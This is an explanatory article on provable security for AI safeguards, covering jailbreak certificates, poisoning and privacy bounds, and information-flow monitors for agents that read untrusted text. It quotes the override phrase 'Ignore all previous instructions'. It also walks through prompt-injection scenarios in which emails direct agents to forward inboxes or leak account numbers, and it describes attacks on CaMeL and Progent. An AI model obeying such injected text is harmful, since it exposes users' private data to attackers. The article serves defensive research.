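The judge is usually another AI model, which causes problems. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Worse, a defence could run the judge internally and block every answer the judge flags as unsafe. The defence would then get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge misses harmful answers.

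People also disagree about what counts as harm. Villa and colleagues accept that governments and companies will choose different versions of φ, and that without regulation the developer decides. Even people who agree on the definition may be unable to apply it. Rando and colleagues observe that someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Deciding which attacks should count is also hard. Researchers who study image classifiers usually limit how much the attacker may change the picture, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the right answer and so isn't an attack. A harmful answer from a chatbot is harmful whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on the prompt. But some prompts still shouldn't count. Rando and colleagues mention a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.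 This looks like a counterexample to Villa and colleagues' assumption that an adversary who leaves the training data alone has no trivial wins, and the definition of φ would have to account for it.

Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, held by some researchers, that jailbreaks are conceptually the simpler problem because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier has to give the right answer for every picture. This would simplify the problem if those outputs could be specified.

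Another difficulty is that AI models are learned. The designers of AES chose its mixing step so that they could count active S-boxes, but nobody chooses a model's weights to make a proof possible. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le et al., 2025) points out that developers usually add safety training after a model has learned its other abilities, and that security added late often leaves gaps. Models also have no strict boundary between the developer's instructions and the user's text. According to the same paper, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

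Learning also affects what the guarantee means. The AIOracle game trains a new model every time, so its probabilities are averages over training runs. A 4 percent bound on the adversary's success could come from a training method that produces a completely broken model one time in 25 and a perfect one otherwise. The company deploys only one model, and it can't determine from the bound whether that model is broken.

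Finally, AI safeguards lack a hardness assumption. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving badly, some prompt will trigger the behaviour. A safeguard could still be secure if that prompt took too long to find. Every encrypted message has a key that unlocks it, and encryption is secure because people have good reason to believe that finding the key takes too long. There is no comparable reason to believe this of harmful prompts, which attackers keep finding.

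### Can a game with an undefined rule prove anything?

If nobody can compute φ, nobody can calculate p or ε for a real assistant. A sceptic could therefore say that a theorem about these numbers proves very little, even if the algebra is correct.

Villa and colleagues let each application or policy supply φ. Their composition theorem is supposed to hold for every choice of φ, so its proof doesn't depend on what "harmful" means. They argue that designers who want measurable security should break the problem into smaller ones, secure each part and rely on a theorem to combine them. Cryptographers routinely work this way. For example, a proof about a protocol may assume only that its encryption is secure, without specifying the scheme.

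Another of their theorems shows that the definitions have real consequences. It concerns a strict form of privacy for training data. The adversary chooses all the training examples except one, offers two candidates for the last, and has to work out from the finished model which one the system used. Suppose the system is so private that no adversary guesses right with probability above ½ + ε. Now train it to tell cats from dogs on n labelled pictures, and swap the labels one at a time. Each swap can change the probability of a given answer by at most 2ε. After n swaps all the labels are reversed, and the system should call cats "dogs" as reliably as it called them "cats" before. This is possible only if

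p ≤ ½ + nε

The argument assumes that the system learns equally well whatever the two categories are called. With 10,000 pictures and ε at one in a million, the classifier can be right at most 51 percent of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of privacy conflicts with usefulness. That is true if ε must be as small as cryptographers normally require. If ε is one in 10,000, the bound is above 100 percent, so there is no conflict.

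In this example φ is simple, because every picture shows either a cat or a dog. The sceptic is right about the harder cases. The composition theorem still requires a proof for each part, and nobody has proved that any large language model is complete and secure for a predicate such as "accurate and useful". The theorem does give a reason to split φ up, since a program can check some of the pieces, like the rule about email addresses.

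Rando and colleagues similarly advise researchers who want to understand the problem to work on well-defined parts of it, though they think attacks on vaguely defined safeguards are still worth demonstrating when the danger is obvious. Their example of a well-defined problem is an image classifier whose answer must stay the same when an attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Anyone can check whether an attack stays within that limit and whether it changes the answer. After a decade of research, nobody has found a reliable way to make classifiers robust in this sense, and Rando and colleagues see little hope for the vaguer problems if researchers can't make progress on the precise ones.

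## What do guarantees against bounded changes to inputs or training data prove?

Researchers can prove that an image classifier withstands changes much smaller than 8/255 per pixel. The proof covers every change up to a stated size, however the attacker finds it. The result is a certificate, which is a proved bound on what such attacks can change, computed for a particular input or model. The same approach gives certificates against bounded changes to prompts and training data.

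### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. To classify a picture, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and its standard deviation σ sets its strength. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

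Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the vote. They measure distance by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If a noisy copy gets the most common answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, the vote stays the same for every picture within the distance

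R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

With only two possible answers, A and B, the proof is short:

1. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the picture. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud but leaves the classifier as it was.
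2. The defender knows only that the classifier answers A on 99 percent of the original cloud. The proof therefore assumes the worst classifier that fits this fact, which answers B wherever the moved cloud gains most over the original. That region turns out to be everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.
3. For 99 percent of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. This is a distance of 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16.
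4. If the attacker moves the cloud by less than 1.16, its centre stays on the near side, and so does more than half of the cloud. A still wins the vote.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. Cohen and colleagues also showed that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because the worst classifier in step 2 would change its answer just beyond R.

A distance of 1.16 is small for a picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 0.003, about three-quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a distance of 12.2, more than ten times the radius. The certificate also doesn't cover a more concentrated change such as a sticker that alters 1,000 values by 100 levels each, which produces a distance of 12.4.

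Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore has a small chance, chosen in advance, of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture. According to *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the vote, certifying 50,000 pictures this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Sampling also limits the radius that can be proved. With σ = 0.5, even 100,000 identical answers prove a radius of only about 1.9 at 99.9 percent confidence. More noise would raise this limit but also make the picture harder to recognise.

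Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a system classifies correctly and can certify up to a given radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 37 percent at 1. Later systems first clean up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise (*Beyond Classification*, 2025). Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71 percent at 0.5 with this method in 2022. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved the method by preparing the classifier for the flaws the cleaning leaves.

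*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by building a network whose output can never move further than its input. In the two-answer case, a score 0.3 above the decision boundary therefore certifies a radius of 0.3 after a single run, with no chance of sampling error. The largest networks have two billion parameters. One reaches 41.2 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and is right 57 percent of the time when there is no attacker. Another reaches 22.4 percent at a radius of 1, which is below what smoothing achieved in 2019, and is right 41 percent of the time when there is no attacker. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the best certified accuracy at 36/255 is 81.7 percent.

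*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, against 29.2 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. Its method measures distance by adding up the absolute changes, so these numbers are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues. It also replaces the network with a linear approximation near each picture. Unless someone bounds the error of that approximation, the certificate may not hold for the network itself.

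### Certificates for prompts

A jailbreak attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, therefore assume a limit on how much text the attacker adds. Suppose the company's filter blocks a plain forbidden request, and an attacker tries to get it through by appending up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under their method, erase-and-check, the company runs the filter on the whole message, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the message if the filter flags any version.

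One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the company blocks the message whatever the attacker appended. The 21 checks cover all of the about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows.

The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's detection rate without an attack. Meta's language model Llama 2, used as the filter, recognised 92 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test set, so erase-and-check catches at least 92 percent of them with any such ending added. A small classifier trained for the task recognised all the harmful requests in the set. Each additional check increases the chance of blocking a harmless prompt, but erase-and-check still passed 97 percent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with the small classifier.

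The cost rises quickly if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. For a message of 100 tokens, the counts are roughly as follows:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Filter checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee against attacks that scatter their tokens, although they knew of no such attack. Cryptographers generalise from known attacks in much the same way. In practice, a company could use the guarantee only against attacks with two or three scattered tokens.

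SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies smoothing to prompts. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, runs the model on every copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Many automatically generated jailbreaks end in a string of gibberish that stops working after a few typos. The certificate, which appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that this string is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. If the random changes disable the attack in one copy with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

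Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

SmoothLLM's guarantee gives the chance that the attack fails in at least half of the copies of the prompt. It relies on an assumption about how an attack will behave, which nobody can check for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Erase-and-check instead relies on an assumption about the length of the added text, which anyone can measure.

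Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the assumption rarely holds even for known attacks. On Llama 2, the success rate of gibberish endings fell steeply as more characters changed, but their fitted curve levels off at about 1.3 percent instead of reaching zero. They therefore allow a fraction ε of the sufficiently altered copies to remain dangerous.

In their example, a 240-character prompt ends with a 100-character attack, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters. They set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. There is a 98 percent chance that at least six of the changes fall in the attack, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93. By the formula, ten copies then stop the attack more than 99.9 percent of the time, but this requires running the model ten times.

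That figure is too optimistic if some attacks survive typos better than others, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε by averaging over many attacks. Suppose one ending in 20 survives almost any typo and the other 19 never survive one. The average is still 5 percent, but the vote fails every time on the ending that survives, however many copies the defender makes, and an attacker will look for that ending. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the defence while it runs, and they tested only two models, each with seven billion parameters.

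Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, do without any assumption about fragility. They smooth a detector that judges whether a prompt is harmful. In one version, the noise hides each token with probability β. If an attacker has changed d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability βᵈ, and the detector then sees just what it would have seen without the attack. So if the detector flags a fraction pA of the noisy copies of the original prompt, it flags at least

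pA − (1 − βᵈ)

of the noisy copies of the altered one. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, this is pA − 0.99. Even a detector that flags every copy of the original is guaranteed to flag only 1 percent of the copies after the attack.

The system must therefore block a prompt even when the detector flags only very few of its copies. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at about one copy in 22,000. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate then covers changes to about two tokens on average, and calculating it takes a million samples per prompt. In their comparison, the average number of token changes covered fell to zero at a threshold of 10 percent. They used a set of harmless prompts to help choose the low threshold, but did not independently measure how many other harmless prompts it would block.

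A much larger radius would not make sense for prompts this short. Changing one word can turn a request for a bomb recipe into a request for a cake recipe, and the detector's output should then change. Chen and colleagues estimate that removing about three well-chosen tokens makes a typical request in their test harmless. But a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the harmful meaning. Better proofs cannot fix this problem, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

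Other designs face a trade-off between robustness and understanding. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) bases each vote on a random selection of tokens. If an attacker edits three of 100 tokens, a selection of 20 misses all three edits 51 percent of the time, but a selection of 50 misses them only 12 percent. Smaller selections give a stronger guarantee but make the request harder to judge. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tries to ease this problem by repairing each disrupted prompt before the model answers.

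In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check against attacks outside the certified class. They collected 100 jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language, such as role-play scenarios, and tried them on six models. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3 percent of the time without a defence, 15.2 percent with SmoothLLM and 13.2 percent with erase-and-check. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two. Erase-and-check did equally well however much text it erased, as expected when there is no separate attack string to remove. The jailbreaks achieved these rates without being adapted to the defences. The theorems are still correct, since they don't cover jailbreaks of this kind.

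### Poisoned training data

For training data, the attack class is usually defined by a limit on how many items the attacker can add or change. In a simple certificate that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, the defender divides the data into groups, using a rule that depends only on each item's content. The defender then trains a separate model on each group and takes a vote of the models' predictions.

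Suppose 50 models are each trained on a separate group of data, and 38 call a message harmful while 12 call it safe. Each item the attacker adds lands in one group, so it can change at most one vote. After 12 added items, the vote is still at least 26 to 24 for "harmful". A thirteenth could produce a tie, so the certificate covers 12. Editing an existing item may move it to another group and change two votes, so the same vote withstands only six edits. The proof does not depend on what the poisoned items contain or how the models learn.

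The weakness is that each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test pictures against nine added training pictures. Large language models would be much harder to protect. NIST's figure of 0.001 percent of a billion documents is 10,000 documents. Each of those could corrupt a different model, so the defender would need more than 20,000 models to outvote the corrupted ones, each trained on fewer than 50,000 documents.

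*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses random noise instead of groups. It smooths over the training labels by taking a vote among the predictions the classifier would make if random labels were changed. The guarantee covers an attacker who mislabels pictures, but not one who alters the pictures themselves.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits what a single training record can do, though its usual purpose is to protect the people whose records are in the data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

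Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Suppose an attacker thinks the company is equally likely to have trained on D, which contains your medical record, or on D′, which has someone else's instead. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, they rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, or a probability of 73 percent. An attacker who was already 90 percent sure could become at most 96 percent sure.

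These limits hold whatever method the attacker uses. The inequality applies to the trained model, so it also applies to anything the attacker works out from the model, even with unlimited computing power and a copy of every other record. Like the proof for the one-time pad, the proof of these limits needs no hardness assumption. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting each record's influence on the model during training and then adding noise. They often accept a slightly weaker definition, which allows the limit to fail with a tiny probability δ.

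The guarantee protects one record at a time. If a secret appears in ten records, the exponent becomes 10ε, and with ε = 1 the odds can rise by a factor of 22,000. The same arithmetic limits the effect of poisoning. If a model trained on clean data has a 0.1 percent chance of some failure, three poisoned records can raise it to at most 2 percent when ε = 1. With seven, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so there is no guarantee.

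The conflict that Villa and colleagues found between privacy and usefulness arises only when an attacker has almost no advantage in identifying a single record. They call this advantage ε, but it is not the ε of differential privacy. When the ε of differential privacy is 1, the attacker's advantage can be as high as 0.23. For their cat-and-dog classifier with 10,000 pictures, the upper bound on accuracy is then over 2,000, so it does not limit accuracy. For the bound to fall to 95 percent, the ε of differential privacy would have to be about 0.0002.

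Developers use much larger values of ε. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in 2025, with ε of at most 2 for each 1,024-token passage. At that level, Villa and colleagues' argument does not apply, and the model can learn what many records have in common. The privacy guarantee still reduces performance. Google reported that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

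Villa and colleagues consider it excessive to treat every record as secret. They suggest removing confidential records before training, handling them separately during training, or blocking answers that reveal them. Each option requires identifying what is confidential, which they point out is another classification problem for an AI system.

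## What can be proved about agents that read untrusted text?

Certificates for prompts cover small changes, such as 20 added tokens, but a prompt injection can be any length and can read like ordinary office mail. Several research groups therefore assume that an attacker can fool the model, and try to prove limits on what the agent can then do. They put a trusted program, called a runtime monitor, between the model and its tools (the functions it can call, for instance to send an email). The monitor allows or refuses each tool call according to fixed rules, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. If the rules let the email assistant send mail only to addresses the user typed, no injection can make it send mail to any other address.

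Programmers used a similar approach against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. They set the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so the database could not treat the text as a command. As Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, this solved the problem, rather than better detection of malicious input. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so developers have to keep them apart outside the model.

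### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent's work between two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the three newest emails and wants it sent to a manager. CaMeL works roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no emails, and writes a short program: fetch three emails, get a summary, send it to the manager.
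2. A trusted interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable, and the planning model never sees them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter tags every piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from tagged data inherits the restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

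If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and nobody can add one after the emails arrive, though the injection can still corrupt the summary.

The tags matter when a plan mixes private and hostile text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply and sends it to the attacker. An injection can make the model copy the notes into the reply. With tags, the interpreter blocks the reply because the model's input included the private notes. It also blocks an honest reply for the same reason.

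Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. The drop in completed tasks can be much larger. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks for *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the policy checks off and only 18 with them on. The sample was small, with 16 tasks run three times each, but the checks also reduced completions with a second model.

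CaMeL came without a security proof, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks in its interpreter. The first is a variant of an example known since 1974. A program starts with two public flags, A and B, both on. If the user's bank balance is high, it switches A off. If A is still on, it switches B off. It then sends an email if B is on. The email goes out only when the balance is high, so its arrival reveals a secret. But in that case the program never changed B, so B still has its public tag and the check lets the email through. The second leak comes from a loop around the interpreter that retries failed runs without tracking tags. Whether a run fails can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal a little more.

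### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the model chooses one tool call at a time rather than having to plan them all in advance. FIDES puts two labels on all data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When data is combined, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Any mixture of trusted and untrusted text is labeled untrusted.

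FIDES can then enforce two rules before each tool call:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending money, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

If the model read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and it could not take any further consequential actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables. The model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass on, for example to a tool that posts the contents in a chat. If the task depends on the contents, the model can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence, so a policy may allow it to affect an action, although that bit could still determine whether the agent pays an invoice.

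Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never passes secret data directly to someone who may not read it. An observer could still learn something about the data from which tools the agent calls. A stronger property, noninterference, requires everything an observer sees to be independent of the secrets. Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would almost entirely stop an agent from using publicly visible tools once it had read anything secret.

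FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo except two, which its designers considered outside the scope of its policies, according to Garby and colleagues. It completed 8 percent more tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with o1, than a simpler agent that had to obey the same rules without hidden variables. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery in FIDES reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

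### Progent and its adaptive test

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with rules that depend only on the tool's name and the values the agent passes to it. One rule might allow the agent to post chat messages, but only to the user. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent works.

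Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent emails in the user's chat, so it needs more permissions. One of those recent emails contains an injection, which may fool the policy-writing model into proposing a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox.

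Progent handles both requests with a solver, a program that answers certain logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that does more than remove permissions needs approval, including one that removes one permission and adds another. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker fools every model involved. But the theorem does not guarantee that the original policy was right or that the approver will notice a bad request.

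Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without a noticeable loss of usefulness. Shi and colleagues approved every request for more permissions in this test, to simulate a careless user. The theorem gives no protection in that case, so the 1.0 percent reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. Only 6 percent of the proposed changes needed approval, so asking a person each time might be practical.

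In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent. Their attack targeted the model that writes the policies and presented the harmful action as a routine step of the task. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
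| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. The test used only eight user tasks from each group. Both the agent and the policy writer were Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every injection in the workspace tasks even without a defence. The researchers did not try a gradient-based attack, or one that stays within the actions Progent already allows. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this approach, but they are open about these limits. Progent's designers had found similar rates, about 0.5 to 4.2 percent, with their own adaptive attacks.

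Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2 percent to 27.1 percent, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys injections

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents, even when they work perfectly. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker can ask for a meeting too, so what the attacker sees depends on Alice's private data, which noninterference rules out. Someone could write an exception for this task, but every task would need its own.

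An obeyed injection also does not always count as a leak. If the attacker writes "send your calendar" instead of asking for a meeting, and the assistant obeys, the attacker learns only what asking for a meeting would have revealed.

Dongol solves this problem in PlanTERS, a framework published in November 2026, by comparing the real agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Two possible values of a secret "leak" if the attacker can send the same input in both cases and see different results. The real agent is relatively secure if

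leaks of the real agent ⊆ leaks of the reference agent

The attacker may need a different input, such as a genuine meeting request, to get the same leak from the reference agent. Alice's assistant therefore passes when it sends the calendar. It fails if an injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do that. The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions ahead of time, which can leak data that the program itself would have kept secret.

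An agent can meet the definition and still leak an entire secret. Suppose a plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit PIN once and tells them whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, such as 1234 and 5678, the stranger could have told them apart without the injection by guessing 1234, so the agent counts as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the input to the reference agent must not depend on the secret. The agent fails this version because a single fixed guess cannot distinguish most pairs of PINs.

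Each proof in PlanTERS applies to a particular threat model, which has three axes:

| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| What the attacker observes | The content and order of the agent's messages (event level); the timing of each step as well (step level); or also refused requests and the pages the agent reads |
| How the model follows instructions | The attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when, for one attack, a class of attacks or all of them |
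| What an obeyed instruction does | It makes one tool call, runs a whole program, or corrupts a quarantined model's answer |

### The leaky summariser and the fence theorem

Dongol's simplest example is an agent that summarises an email for Alice. The agent can also open web pages, although this task does not require it to.

1. The plan looks up Alice's account number.
2. The plan reads an email from the attacker. The email contains an instruction to open the attacker's web page and include the account number in the request.
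3. The model obeys. The monitor allows the request because the agent has permission to open web pages.
4. The plan continues and shows Alice her summary.

The attacker sees a request containing the account number, so the request differs depending on whether the number is 1111 or 2222. The reference agent never opens a page, so the attacker would see nothing in either case. The real agent leaks information that the reference agent does not, so it is not relatively secure.

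Now suppose the monitor has a fence, a rule that withdraws the agent's permission to open web pages as soon as it reads an untrusted email. The model still makes the request in step 3, but the monitor blocks it. The attacker sees nothing, regardless of the account number, and Alice still gets her summary.

The fence theorem extends this result to every plan and a very wide range of model behaviour. It requires that:

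- the fence covers every tool that an injection can call, and nothing restores those permissions later
- each injection makes only one tool call
- the times at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers, although the contents of its requests may
- the attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing
- the agent eventually finishes.

The proof matches the real agent's steps with those of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the model has received no injected instructions, so both agents act identically. After that, the monitor refuses every injected call with no visible effect, while the reference agent waits. All other steps belong to the plan, and the monitor treats them the same way for both agents. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. This argument also proves the stricter version of relative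 security.

An agent that handles one email after another never finishes. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for this case, provided the model does not keep obeying injections forever. The monitor may also restore permissions whenever a new session clears everything untrusted from the model's context. Restoring them earlier is unsafe because the model can still obey an injection in an old email.

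The fence has to be up before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the plan reads an email and raises the fence one step later, an injected call can run before the fence is up, carrying anything already in the agent's memory.

A fence also restricts the plan. An assistant cannot answer an email after reading it if the fence has removed its permission to send mail. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the permission too. Even a monitor that refuses everything is relatively secure, so designers must check separately that the agent can still do its job.

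### Approving a tool or an exact message

An agent that must send mail after reading untrusted text could ask Alice for approval. In one design, she reads the proposed reply, and her approval allows the agent to send one email. Suppose an injection causes the model to email her private data to someone else after she approves the reply but before the plan sends it. The monitor allows this email because it checks only that an approval exists. It then blocks the reply Alice approved, because the injected email has used up the approval.

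In a safer design, Alice approves the exact text of the reply. Suppose the private data is a four-digit code and Alice has approved the reply "4921". If the code is 4921, the monitor allows the injected email, which arrives one step early, and then blocks the planned one. If the code is different, the monitor blocks the injected email and the plan sends 4921 at the usual time. The attacker receives a single email containing 4921 in both cases, so the messages alone reveal nothing about the code. But an attacker who can measure when the email arrives learns whether the code is 4921. For a random code, this usually rules out only one possibility in 10,000.

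### What the machine-checked proof covers

Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. They are about 31,600 lines long and include verdicts on 25 small agents. AI models helped write the theorems and proofs, but Isabelle checked all of them. The main risk, as with the Wi-Fi proof, is that the theorem leaves out something a real system does.

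The theorem assumes that every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor, that a refused request has no effect the attacker can see, and that a new session clears the model's memory. A reported attack on ChatGPT broke the last assumption by storing an instruction in the chatbot's long-term memory, which ChatGPT loaded into later conversations. Dongol models this attack and shows that the protection works again if the monitor treats the stored memory as untrusted text.

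The 25 verdicts also match some of the experiments. Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues broke, leaks in PlanTERS however the agent marks untrusted text, because the attacker may choose how the model behaves and some possible model would treat the marked text as an instruction. A tagging system like CaMeL's also leaks if a quarantined model's answer determines which of two harmless public messages the plan sends. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol does not model it.

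### LLMbda

PlanTERS does not cover an agent whose model chooses each action as it goes. Garby and colleagues address such agents with LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents, first published in February 2026. Its theorem covers every program in the language, including those that run new code written by a model.

Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Once a conversation contains untrusted text, everything the model writes in it counts as untrusted, including code. To keep an untrusted email out of the main conversation, a program can open a separate conversation for it, get an answer and discard that conversation. A programmer can therefore build the equivalent of CaMeL's quarantined model, but the language doesn't require one. LLMbda also prevents leaks like the one with the two flags by stopping a program that tries to change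 public state after a secret has influenced which instructions it runs.

The theorem is a form of noninterference. For secrecy, it means that secrets cannot influence public results. Language models answer at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the results instead of single runs. It makes an exception for programs that get stuck or never finish, since a secret may affect whether that happens. If a program fails to finish with probability d₁ for one secret and d₂ for another, the statistical distance between the visible results (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is at most

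(d₁ + d₂) / 2

For example, failure rates of 2 and 4 percent give a limit of 3 percentage points. Repeated runs can reveal more, as in CaMeL's retry loop, but the theorem also applies to a retry loop written inside LLMbda.

Garby and colleagues proved all this in Lean, another proof checker. They also wrote the agent harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its instructions, in Lean, so their theorems are about the program that actually runs. CaMeL's rules, by contrast, exist only as ordinary Python code. As far as Garby and colleagues know, no earlier harness had machine-checked security theorems of this kind. Lean does not verify the language model or the network connection to it. The proofs treat the model as a source of random answers and do not assume that it behaves well.

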